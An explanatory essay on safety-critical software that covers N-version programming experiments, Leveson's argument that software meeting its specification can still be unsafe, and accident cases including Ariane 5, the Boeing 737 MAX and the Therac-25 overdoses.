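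Other precautions govern how a program stores and passes on permission to do something dangerous. The program should start in a safe state and need a deliberate change to leave it. It should not treat the absence of an "armed" signal as proof that a weapon is safe. A pattern of all zeros should not trigger a critical action, because failed hardware often produces one. To keep steps in order, each routine can write its signature to a shared variable, called a baton, which the last routine checks before it acts.

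When a check fails, the program can return to an earlier state and try a different piece of code, but this does not help if it has already turned a motor or opened a valve. Most safety-critical systems therefore have a fail-safe state, which is always safe and can be reached from any other state. A faulty traffic light, for example, blinks red in all directions. The X-29, an experimental aircraft too unstable for a pilot to fly unaided, could not simply switch its computers off, so if they failed, a simpler analogue device took over and let the pilot land. Emergency functions can also do damage. One meant to destroy equipment accidentally blew up 72 French weather balloons.

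In 1983, J. C. Higgs described a turbine controller that combined several of these ideas. It had to be able to close the steam valves within a few hundred milliseconds and must never open them by mistake. Higgs put supervision and the less important control functions on one processor, whose loss could not endanger the turbine. A small program on another processor checked incoming signals, its own memory and its own operation. If a check failed, separate hardware put the output into a safe state. To make the timing predictable, the small program allowed only one kind of interruption, which stopped the processor after a fatal memory fault. The design still required the self-checking code to be almost free of errors, but this was much less code to get right.

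### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Hardware engineers protect against a broken part by installing a spare. A copy of a program contains the same errors as the original, so advocates of N-version programming had several teams write the program separately from one specification and took a majority vote of their outputs. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, independently of the others, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a million. This calculation multiplies probabilities as an AND gate does, and it depends on the same assumption that failures are independent.

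John Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in an experiment published in full in January 1986. Students wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Nine versions came from the University of Virginia and 18 from the University of California, Irvine. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a separate reference program.

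Most versions were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, or just under 1 percent. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 130 such inputs. On two inputs, eight versions failed together. Some programmers had made the same natural mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision.

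Programmers can work apart and still find the same cases difficult. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had put this into a model in 1985. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a particular input. Across all inputs, the probability that two separately written versions both fail is the average of θ², and

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Multiplying the two average failure rates gives only the first term, so it is correct only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose that versions never fail on 99 percent of inputs but fail with probability 0.1 on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in a thousand, as before, but two versions fail together on one in 10,000 rather than one in a million. A vote among three versions would fail about 2.8 times in 10,000, compared with 10 times for a single version. This improvement is far smaller than the 300-fold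 improvement expected if the versions failed independently.

Critics, especially Algirdas Avižienis and his group at UCLA, who had developed N-version programming, objected that Knight and Leveson had not followed the method rigorously enough, and that stricter development rules and more testing would have removed many of the shared errors. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only whether failures were independent, and that critics had attributed wider conclusions to them. The objection is a good reason not to apply the figure of 1,255 to professional teams. But it does not restore the assumption of independence, because stricter rules could reduce the number of errors and still leave the remaining ones concentrated on the difficult inputs.

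Voting is even less effective against errors in the specification, which Ericson had put near the top of his list of problems. All the teams start from the same mistake, and the more closely they follow the specification, the more likely their versions are to agree on a dangerous output.

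## How software that meets its specification can cause an accident

Voting cannot catch a dangerous instruction that every version of a program carries out correctly. In her 1986 survey, Leveson argued that such instructions cause accidents and that reliability figures do not count them. She did not number her steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A program does harm only when machines or people act on its outputs.
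2. Whether an output is dangerous depends on the state of the machine, its operators and the environment when the output takes effect.
3. The people who write a specification can overlook some of those states, or hold false beliefs about the machine.
4. A program can therefore follow its specification exactly and still bring about a hazard.
5. Engineers judge a program's reliability by how rarely it departs from its specification.
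6. A perfectly reliable program can therefore be unsafe.

Few engineers would dispute steps 1 and 2. Step 3 is a factual claim that needs supporting cases. Step 5 is closer to a definition, and critics can reject it.

This shows only that such accidents are possible. In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) went further, claiming that nearly all accidents involving software have resulted from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. She gave no count, but by then she had spent 30 years taking part in accident investigations or reading their reports. Testing may skew the record, because it finds coding errors more easily than missing requirements, so many coding errors are removed before they can hurt anyone.

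### A reactor with its valves held steady

Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser in the British chemical industry, described one of the clearest cases. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a chemical reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser, which carried heat away from the reaction. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave all the controlled variables as they were and sound an alarm.

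One day the computer had just added catalyst and was starting to increase the flow of cooling water when a sensor signalled that the oil in a gearbox was low. The computer sounded the alarm and held every valve where it was, so the flow of cooling water stayed low. The operators checked the oil and found that its level was normal. By then the reactor had overheated. Its relief valve opened and discharged the contents into the atmosphere.

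Holding the valves still keeps a reactor steady only if it was steady already. The temperature T of the contents follows

C·dT/dt = P − Q,

where C is their heat capacity, P is the heat that the reaction produces per second, and Q is the heat that the cooling removes. The rule roughly fixed Q but did nothing about P. Suppose the vessel holds five tonnes of a liquid like water, the reaction produces 500 kilowatts, and the cooling removes 200. The temperature then rises by about 50 degrees an hour, and usually faster as time passes, because most reactions speed up with heat.

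Kletz asked whether the managers had wanted a steady flow of water or a steady temperature. The programmers could not tell from the instruction, and they may not have known enough about the reactor to notice the ambiguity. A team had studied the plant for hazards, but it treated the computer as a black box and did not ask what the computer would do if an alarm came just after it had added catalyst.

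### A missile, a door and two engines

The reactor's specification left out a case, whereas the specification in an accident with an F-18 fighter contained a false assumption about time. The aircraft's computer opened the mechanism that held a missile on the wing, then closed it after the time allowed for launch. The designers had underestimated how long the rocket would need to build up enough thrust to leave, so the mechanism held the burning missile on the wing, and the aircraft went violently out of control. More tests of whether the program closed the mechanism on schedule would all have passed. Preventing the accident required timing the rocket or adding a sensor to confirm that the missile had gone.

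A command can also become dangerous if the machine carries it out long after someone gives it. Mechanics working on the weapons bay door of a B-1A bomber had fitted a mechanical block to keep it open. During a test, someone in the cockpit pressed the switch to close the door. The block held the door open, but the computer kept the command active. When the mechanics finished and removed the block about two hours later, the door closed. Nobody was hurt. Nobody had specified how long a command should remain valid, and nobody had tested this situation. After the incident, the programmers changed the software to discard any command not completed within a certain time.

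In August 1983, the crew of a United Airlines Boeing 767 descending towards Denver had to shut down both engines because they were overheating. The aircraft glided for about four minutes before the crew restarted them. Accounts at the time blamed the flight computer, which had slowed the engines to save fuel and so let ice build up in them. The trouble lay in the goal of saving fuel. Running the engines faster uses more fuel on every descent, while icing is a danger on only a few, so a program judged by its average fuel consumption would look better if it ignored ice.

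These cases support step 3 because the software in each apparently did what its designers had asked. But the accounts are short, and Leveson chose them to illustrate a point, so they provide little evidence of how often such accidents happen. Investigators documented two later cases much more fully.

### Ariane 5

*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of an independent inquiry board, explains the loss of Europe's new rocket on its first flight. On 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, the rocket veered off course at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, broke up and exploded.

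The accident was caused by software that Ariane 5 inherited from Ariane 4. Two identical units, one of them a backup, measured the rocket's motion and passed the results to the main computer. Part of their program aligned the instruments before lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for a while afterwards, so that the crew would not have to restart the alignment if the countdown was interrupted late. Ariane 5 did not need this, but the engineers kept the function for commonality, and it ran for about the first 40 seconds of flight.

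The function calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, whose maximum value is 32,767. The programmers had protected four of seven such conversions against numbers that were too large. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, reasoning that those values would stay within range. The values did stay within range on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity much faster, and the value overflowed.

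The specification required a unit to report any such error and shut its processor down. This makes sense for a random hardware fault, because the backup can take over. But the backup ran the same program on the same motion data, so it had already shut down a fraction of a second earlier.

The main computer then interpreted an error message from the active unit as flight data and tried to correct a deviation that had not occurred. According to ESA's *Ariane 501 presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996), the nozzles swivelled to an extreme position, the rocket veered abruptly, and the boosters began to tear away from the core, which correctly triggered self-destruction.

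Testing could have revealed the problem, but the tests of the complete control system simulated the units' outputs instead of using the real units. BTW Media reports that the board also found no Ariane 5 trajectory data in the units' specification, so a tester who relied on it had no reason to try the new rocket's velocities. The alignment program had worked on Ariane 4 and became dangerous on Ariane 5 without any change to its code. The Therac-25 also inherited software from an earlier machine.

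### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, reports that Indonesia's transport safety committee listed nine contributing factors in its final report. Several concerned MCAS, a flight-control program that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too high. AirInsight quotes the committee as saying that MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps up, and that during development Boeing increased the most it could move the tail at one time to 2.5 degrees.

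MCAS took the angle from a single sensor. Mechanics had fitted the Lion Air aircraft with a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated, so its readings were about 21 degrees too high. Once the crew raised the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain used the trim switches to bring it up again, but the false reading persisted, so after a few seconds MCAS pushed the nose down again. This happened more than 20 times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who did less to counter the movements, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

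The same aircraft had flown to Jakarta the evening before with the same faulty sensor. MCAS activated on that flight too, but a third pilot was riding in the cockpit, and the crew switched off the motor that moved the tail. The hazard arose on both flights, but the outcomes differed because of what the people on board noticed and did.

Boeing's hazard analysis rated an unintended MCAS command as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds. US guidance allowed a major event up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one only about once in a billion. An assumption about human reactions could therefore relax the demands on the equipment 10,000-fold. Indonesian investigators, quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, called the assumption incorrect.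 Boeing had not examined repeated false activations, and the manuals did not tell pilots about MCAS.

Kroll and colleagues write that Boeing argued to regulators that the program had already performed well on a military aircraft, the KC-46 tanker. This argument repeated the Ariane mistake, because the two aircraft used the program differently. The tanker's version compared readings from two sensors and disengaged when the pilot pulled back on the control column.

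The crash is a less clear-cut example than the reactor because some parts did fail. The sensor was wrong, and according to World of Aviation, the committee found that Boeing had not correctly enabled an alert that should have warned of disagreement between the sensors. MCAS itself worked as designed. A better sensor would have saved this flight but left the aircraft exposed to the next false reading. In March 2019, a false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which crashed with 157 people on board. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and activates only once for each high reading.

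### Perrow and Three Mile Island

The American sociologist Charles Perrow thought some accidents of this kind were unavoidable. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) begins with the nuclear plant at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a series of small faults on 28 March 1979 caused about half of a reactor's core to melt.

The pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. Emergency pumps started automatically, but someone had left their valves closed after maintenance, so no water got through. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down, all as designed. Then the relief valve stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for more than two hours. A lamp in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. Meanwhile, steam in the reactor pushed water up into a tank whose level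 the operators were watching. The gauge read high, and they had been trained not to let the tank fill, so they cut back the emergency cooling water.

Perrow attributed this to two properties of the plant. The first, *interactive complexity*, means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. The second, *tight coupling*, means that one step follows another quickly, in a fixed order, with few chances to pause or substitute something else. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its many surprises rarely become disasters. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in fairly simple ways.

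Perrow thought that no organisation could fully meet the demands of a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity requires operators who are free to investigate and improvise, but tight coupling leaves no time for this and requires strict central control. Extra safety devices add further interactions. Perrow concluded that serious accidents are "normal" in such systems, by which he meant inherent in them, even if rare. He recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

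Leveson accepted Perrow's distinction between accidents caused by a failed part and accidents caused by interactions, but not his conclusion that accidents of the second kind are inevitable. In a 2009 paper in *Organization Studies*, she and three colleagues objected that Perrow had considered essentially one engineering remedy, redundancy. Ariane's second unit shows why redundancy can be useless, but engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify an interaction or add slack. Two plants of the same type can be built with very different amounts of complexity, so it makes little sense to assign a whole industry to one category.

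The history of Three Mile Island supports her. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a similar reactor, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water because the gauge read high. The reactor was at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues about what might happen elsewhere, but the warning did not reach the operators in Pennsylvania. Those operators could not have worked out the interaction in the first few minutes, but the industry already knew about it. The accident was therefore preventable, but Perrow could answer that organisations will always lose some warnings. His thesis is hard to test, because a long period without an accident fits it too.

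### Are these only requirements errors?

A software engineer could accept all these cases and still reject Leveson's conclusion. Nobody wanted a reactor to overheat or an airliner to dive into the sea. If reliability means doing what was intended, and the intention includes keeping people alive, then the programs were unreliable and step 5 is false. On this view, the specifications were wrong and engineers should write better ones.

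The objection has some force, since reliability is usually defined in terms of an intended function, not a document. But testers can't count departures from an intention unless someone has written it down. They need an expected output for each test and normally take it from the specification. The tester of the reactor program would have triggered an alarm, checked that the valves stayed still, and recorded a success. Only a hazard analysis would have shown that this result should count as a failure. Leveson makes a related complaint that risk calculations often leave out inadequate requirements because they are hard to quantify, even though they may matter more than the factors included.

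She denies that engineers need such numbers to make decisions. SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, accepts only evidence that someone can verify by observation, measurement or test, which rules out probabilities of future events. By her account, the Navy lost a submarine about every three years before the program, but it lost none of the submarines in the program during its first 54 years. The program changed much besides its rules of evidence, so this record shows that a safety program can work without such probabilities, but not that leaving them out made the submarines safer.

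Reuse creates another problem for the wider definition. If reliability includes preventing harm, the Ariane alignment program became less reliable when engineers installed it unchanged in a different rocket. "Reliability" can be used this way, but it then describes the program together with its rocket and trajectory. Leveson claims that safety is a property of such a combination and not of the program, so anyone who adopts the wider definition accepts her point.

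Her own use of "requirements error" needs some care, because after any accident someone can write a requirement that would have prevented it. If that is enough to prove the original requirements flawed, nearly all accidents will involve flawed requirements. The claim is informative only if people could have written the missing requirement beforehand, with the knowledge they had. In several of these cases they could have, since the F-18's designers could have timed the rocket, the Ariane engineers knew the new trajectory, and Boeing knew that a sensor can give a false reading.

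The disagreement is partly about words. The Ariane inquiry board attributed the loss of guidance to "specification and design errors in the software" (quoted in This Day in Aviation's *4 June 1996, 12:34:38 UTC, T + 00:00:39*). In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, Le Lann (1996) treated the same loss as a case in system engineering, the work of fitting the parts of a launcher together. Both descriptions fit the events, and either would lead an engineer to check the new trajectory.

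How to divide effort between checking code and finding requirements is a practical question that new definitions cannot settle. Leveson complains that nearly all standards for safety-critical software concentrate on whether the program meets its requirements, partly because engineers have many methods for checking this and few for discovering which requirements matter for safety. She wants a larger share of the effort to go into finding those requirements. Checking the code is still necessary, because a correct requirement doesn't protect anyone if the program fails to implement it.

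## The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation between June 1985 and January 1987. Unlike the chemical reactor and the 737 MAX, it had programming errors in its software. There was no official accident investigation. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and the files of American and Canadian regulators. They found little about how the manufacturer wrote and tested the software, so their account of its development is less certain than their account of what the machine did.

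### Two beams and a turntable

The Therac-25 was a linear accelerator, a machine that speeds up electrons to destroy tumours. The electrons can treat shallow tissue directly. To reach deeper tissue, the machine fires them at a target, which converts their energy into X-rays.

In electron mode, the computer set the beam's energy between 5 and 25 million electron volts, and scanning magnets spread the narrow beam over the treatment area. X-ray mode always used the full 25 million, with an electron current about 100 times greater. It needed the extra current because the flattener, a cone-shaped filter that evened out the X-ray beam, absorbed most of it. The patient received a normal dose when the target and flattener were in place, but if they were missing, the high-current electron beam arrived at full strength. If the magnets were not spreading it either, it struck a spot about a centimetre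 across.

A turntable held the target, the flattener, the scanning magnets and the ion chambers that measured the dose. It had one position for electrons, one for X-rays, and a third, called field light, in which a mirror and a lamp showed the operator where the beam would fall. The machine was not supposed to fire in the third position, so it had no ion chamber there. Three small switches signalled the turntable's position to the computer.

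The main hazard was therefore a high-current beam with the turntable in the wrong place. Engineers knew that all machines with two modes had this hazard, and usually guarded against it with electromechanical interlocks. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), the state-owned company that made the Therac-25, replaced many of these with software checks.

### Six accidents

AECL had the computerised Therac-25 ready for sale in late 1982 and installed eleven, five in the United States and six in Canada. A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and a typical treatment delivers about 200. A whole-body dose of 500 rads kills about half the people who receive it, though a small area of the body can survive more.

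| Place and date | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, 3 June 1985 | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Unknown |
| Hamilton, Ontario, 26 July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer in November; would have needed a new hip | Probably software |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Chronic ulcer, repaired with skin grafts | Unknown |
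| Tyler, Texas, 21 March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died five months later | Data-entry error in the code |
| Tyler, Texas, 11 April 1986 | About 25,000 | Died three weeks later | The same error |
| Yakima, Washington, 17 January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April, already terminally ill with cancer | Counter error in the code |

The dose figures are rough estimates. When clinics later recreated the Tyler fault, their measurements varied greatly because the software started the beam at very different pulse rates on different machines.

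### A correction typed within eight seconds

The first Tyler patient was due to receive 180 rads of electrons on his upper back. The operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, since most of her patients received X-rays, then moved the cursor up and changed it to "e". The other entries were correct, so she pressed the return key several times to accept them. AECL had added this shortcut after operators complained that entering a treatment took too long. The screen showed that the beam was ready, and she turned it on.

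The program consisted of several tasks that ran concurrently and exchanged information through shared variables. Four steps mattered here:

1. The keyboard task stored the mode and energy in a two-byte variable. When the cursor reached the command line at the bottom of the screen, it also set a flag to mark data entry as complete.
2. A task called Hand used one byte to move the turntable.
3. A routine called Datent used the other byte to look up the beam settings. It then called a routine named Magnet, which took about eight seconds to set several bending magnets.
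4. Datent checked the flag. If data entry was complete, the program moved on to its set-up test and did not run Datent again.

The programmer had allowed for an operator who changed the mode during those eight seconds. Magnet called a delay routine, Ptime, once for each magnet, and Ptime was supposed to look for changes. In simplified form:

```
Magnet:
    set the magnet flag
    repeat
        set the next magnet
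        call Ptime
        if Ptime found a change: return to Datent
    until all magnets are set

Ptime:
    repeat
        if the magnet flag is set and the mode has changed:
            clear the magnet flag and return to Magnet
    until the delay is over
    clear the magnet flag
```

The mistake is in the last line. Ptime cleared the flag after the first magnet, so it did not detect changes made while the other magnets were being set. If the operator changed "x" to "e" during that time, Hand moved the turntable to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. The completion flag did not reveal the edit, because it recorded only that the cursor had reached the command line, not whether it was still there. Leveson and Turner found no sign of a check that the turntable and the beam settings agreed.

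Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which of two activities finishes first. AECL later moved the faulty line to the end of Magnet and added a variable to show whether the cursor had left the command line.

In Tyler, the machine shut down after a moment and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the side of the machine listed this as a "dose input 2" error, which an AECL technician later testified meant the dose was either too high or too low. The console showed 6 units delivered out of the 202 requested, because the radiation had saturated the ion chambers and made them read low. The operator pressed "P" to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the second burst hit him. The operator could neither see nor hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

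Three weeks later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient and saw the same message. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with her to reproduce the message. They found that it appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly, and Hager needed practice before he could type fast enough. An AECL engineer could not reproduce the fault until Hager explained this. The operator had become faster with experience, so a hospital could use the machine safely for a long time and then have an accident without any change to the code.

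### A counter that returned to zero

The second Yakima accident had a different cause. The patient was due to receive 86 rads in total, including two small exposures for X-ray films. The operator turned the turntable to the field-light position to check the patient's alignment, then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable back. The beam came on with the mirror still in its path.

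While the machine was getting ready, a routine called Set-Up Test ran several hundred times, adding 1 to a variable named Class3 each time. If Class3 was not zero, another task checked the turntable's position and blocked treatment if it was wrong. If Class3 was zero, the program skipped this check.

Class3 occupied one byte, which can hold numbers from 0 to 255. Adding 1 to 255 gave 0, so the program skipped the check on every 256th pass. The operator gave the "set" command when Class3 was 0. The machine fired the full beam without a target or scanning magnets, and the mirror scattered it over the patient's chest. The console showed no dose, and the machine paused. The operator pressed "P", and the patient probably received a second dose of 4,000 to 5,000 rads.

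AECL corrected the error by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero number instead of adding 1 to it. Edward Miller, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thought the same error had probably caused the Hamilton accident. Leveson and Turner mention this as speculation, since nobody could establish which errors caused the first three overdoses.

### The same error on the Therac-20

AECL had developed two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, with the French company CGR. Both were existing accelerators with a computer added for convenience, and both kept their hardware interlocks. AECL based the Therac-25's software on the Therac-6's and reused Therac-20 routines for electron mode.

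After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, wondered whether the Therac-20 had the same error. His centre used a Therac-20 for teaching. Whenever a new class started, the machine's fuses and circuit breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and then the problem stopped for months. Borger found that beginners edited prescriptions in unusual ways and that certain sequences of edits blew the fuses. The cause was the same data-entry error as at Tyler. On the Therac-20, separate circuits monitored the scanning of the beam and kept it from turning on, so the error was only a nuisance.

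The same programming error killed two people on the Therac-25 but only blew fuses on the Therac-20, which is unusually good evidence that harm depends on more than the software. The comparison is imperfect because the machines and the rest of their software also differed, but the Therac-20's protective circuits directly explain why nobody was hurt on that machine.

*Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance* (2016) goes further and argues that the Therac-20's interlocks hid its software faults, which led people to assume the software had none. This may be partly right, but AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines, so he could hardly have relied on their record. It is clearer that nobody reported the blown fuses to the Therac-25's designers as a sign of a software problem.

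*Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) compares simplified mathematical models of the Therac-20 and Therac-25. It finds that the Therac-20's interlocks prevent a race condition by blocking the command to fire until the flattener is in place, and that adding the same block to the terminal's software repairs the Therac-25 model. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) finds that the modelled Therac-25 is safe if the operator follows the expected steps or presses "enter" extra times, but not if she selects the mode again.

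Such models illustrate the type of error more than they reconstruct the accident. The race in the 2023 paper follows a change from electrons to X-rays, but the Tyler operator changed from X-rays to electrons. A model may also miss that another fault in the same program could disable the proposed software repair. At Yakima, an overflowing counter disabled the software interlock that checked the turntable, whereas a separate circuit would have kept working.

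### A fault tree without software errors

AECL had analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree in March 1983. It assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining ones out of the analysis. It also assumed that computers make errors only because of faulty hardware or random disturbances such as alpha particles.

Even so, the tree included a probability of 10⁻¹¹ for "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ for the computer selecting the wrong mode. The report justified neither figure. If they are rates per hour, eleven machines running day and night would select the wrong mode about once in 2,600 years and the wrong energy about once in a million years.

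The quality assurance manager told users that AECL had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. That is far too little use to support such figures. A program that fails at random, on average once every 10,000 hours, has a 76 percent chance of running for 2,700 hours without failing.

After the Hamilton accident, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction. They suspected one of the turntable's three switches, because a single wrong signal could make the turntable's position ambiguous. AECL changed the design to tolerate the failure of any one switch and claimed that the hazard rate had improved "by at least five orders of magnitude", but it also told the FDA that it could not be firm about the cause of the accident.

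Leveson and Turner guess that the engineers multiplied the failure probability of a switch, typically 10⁻⁵, by those of the other safeguards. If an overdose had required one switch failure and now required two independent ones, its probability would fall by five orders of magnitude, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰. But if software errors can also cause the overdose, with a probability of, say, 10⁻⁴, the total falls by only 9 percent, from 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴.

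Yakima's machine received the new switch logic in September 1985, and a patient there developed a striped burn in December. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed she had been overdosed, partly because of AECL's letter claiming a safety improvement of five orders of magnitude. They investigated her heating pad instead, X-raying it to compare its wires with the stripes.

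In a broader analysis after the accidents, AECL assigned every software event a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, based on the machine's history. This was ten million times the 1983 figure for a wrong energy, if that figure was also per hour. The new rate is not absurd as an overall average. If each of the eleven machines ran for 2,000 hours a year, together they would accumulate 60,000 hours in less than three years, and six accidents in that time would give this rate. However, Leveson and Turner object to using one figure for every kind of software error, which they compare to assigning the same failure rate to every part of a car.

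Such a rate also assumes that the conditions of use stay the same. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) uses the Therac-25 to explain how a software fault with a rare trigger can look random from outside. But the condition that triggered the data-entry error became more common as the Tyler operator typed faster, and in Chicago it rose and fell with each new class of students.

Besides using the new failure rate, AECL hired a consultant to inspect the code for the most dangerous functions, including scanning and energy selection. The consultant found no errors in those two, but their code was too complicated to give much confidence, so AECL added interlocks that did not depend on the computer. This was a sensible response to the uncertainty, and AECL could have done the same in 1983 without knowing any failure rate.

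### Pauses, codes and denied reports

The machine had two ways of stopping. After a "treatment suspend", the operator had to reset it completely. After a "treatment pause", which indicated a less serious problem, she could resume treatment by pressing "P", up to five times. The malfunctions in Tyler and Hamilton produced treatment pauses.

Operators saw pauses often. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Many messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, and the operator's manual did not explain them. Leveson's *Medical Devices* (1995), an appendix to her book *Safeware*, adds that AECL had expected only its own developers to use the messages that appeared in Tyler. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that her instructors had mentioned "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was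 virtually impossible. Pressing "P" was therefore reasonable given what she knew.

In Hamilton, the display showed "no dose" after each attempt, and the operator pressed "P" four times before the machine suspended treatment. Suspending treatment after every dose error might have greatly reduced that patient's injury. It would have done less for the first Tyler patient, whose first burst may already have been lethal, and it would not have helped the second, who received only one burst.

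People disagree about how much the operator's screen and keyboard contributed. *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), a medical physicist's account of two deaths, lists a poor user interface and an obscure error message among the causes. Leveson and Turner call the interface a side issue, although they agree that AECL made it easier to use in ways that made the machine less safe. The Hamilton and Yakima accidents seem to support the first view better, because an operator who understood the message would probably not have fired again, although no message could have prevented the first burst.

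AECL also repeatedly told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. In June 1985 Tim Still, the physicist in Marietta, asked whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading the beam. AECL's engineers called back three days later and said it could not. In February 1986, AECL sent Yakima two pages of technical reasons why its machine could not have caused the burn, and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries. Hager said AECL staff told him in March that they knew of no overdoses, although the company knew about Hamilton and had received Yakima's report. They suggested an electrical fault, but an independent firm found none. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April, four days before the second Tyler patient received his overdose.

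No one can know whether accurate information would have saved him. But Hager found the cause after the second accident by focusing on what the operator had typed, and he would have had more reason to do so after the first if he had known about other burns.

### Regulators and repairs

The FDA had not tested the Therac-25 before it went on sale. AECL only had to notify the agency and show that the machine was substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to one already on the market. Manufacturers had to report serious injuries, but hospitals did not until Congress changed the law in 1990. A government study found that the FDA learned of fewer than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions that occurred in hospitals.

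In November 1985, after the Hamilton accident, Canada's radiation protection bureau asked AECL to make the machine suspend treatment after a dose-rate malfunction and to install an independent device to measure the turntable's position. A consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic had recommended such a device two months earlier. AECL reduced the number of permitted retries from five to three but did not install the device. It had still not met the bureau's other demands when the Tyler accidents happened.

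After the Tyler accidents, AECL first wrote to hospitals telling them to stop using the cursor-up key, remove its cap and insulate the contacts with tape. The FDA rejected the letter because it explained neither the defect nor the danger, then declared the machine defective in May 1986 and demanded a repair plan. AECL submitted a plan in June and revised it five times. In February 1987, after the second Yakima accident, American and Canadian regulators had AECL recommend that hospitals stop using the machine for routine treatment. The recommendation stood until August.

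Hospital physicists also pressed for changes. They formed a user group, compared the faults they had seen, and listed modifications in order of priority. A clinic in Vancouver had already added its own interlock, which AECL called redundant.

The final plan corrected both known errors and made all dose-related interruptions suspend treatment. It also added a circuit to stop the beam after a single excessive pulse, an independent measurement of the turntable's position, and interlocks to prevent firing with the turntable in the wrong place. An AECL manager had claimed that the repairs already planned after Tyler would have prevented the second Yakima overdose. That claim is doubtful, because the proposed pulse circuit depended on the ion chambers, and the turntable had none in the field-light position. The FDA also insisted on a turntable interlock.

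Miller admitted that the FDA could not be certain it had found every dangerous software error, but he was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic consequences. His confidence was reasonable, because a turntable interlock can block the beam regardless of which error has put the turntable in the wrong position.

### How far the case supports Leveson's claim

The Therac-25's software was faulty, so the case does not by itself show that reliable software can be unsafe. The programmer evidently meant Ptime to catch every change of mode and the program to check the turntable on every pass. The software also had little written specification, and an FDA reviewer complained of an apparent lack of one. Leveson and Turner acknowledge that the accidents were unusual in involving coding errors. The reactor and the 737 MAX are better examples of software that did what its designers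 had asked.

Leveson wrote in 1995 that the Therac-25's software was "highly reliable" because it had worked tens of thousands of times before overdosing anyone, and that AECL had mistaken this reliability for safety. The software was reliable if that means only that dangerous errors were rare. Its reliability is harder to defend if the term includes completing treatments without interruption, since the machine malfunctioned 40 times in one day, though the hardware may have caused some of those malfunctions.

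A program can be reliable and still be unsafe. Suppose it gives a lethal dose once in 20,000 treatments. It works 99.995 percent of the time, and a hospital that treats 30 patients a day would expect one such overdose in about two and a half years. Across eleven such hospitals, however, there would be one about every three months. That success rate would be excellent for most equipment, but it is unacceptable here because nothing prevents the program's error from harming the patient.

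The Therac-20 supports Leveson and Turner's stronger conclusion that "safety is a quality of the system in which the software is used", not of the software itself. The quality of the software still matters, since correct code would have prevented the Tyler deaths without any interlock. But an interlock would also have prevented them, and it protects against errors that nobody has found yet. Correcting the data-entry error would not have fixed the Class3 error.

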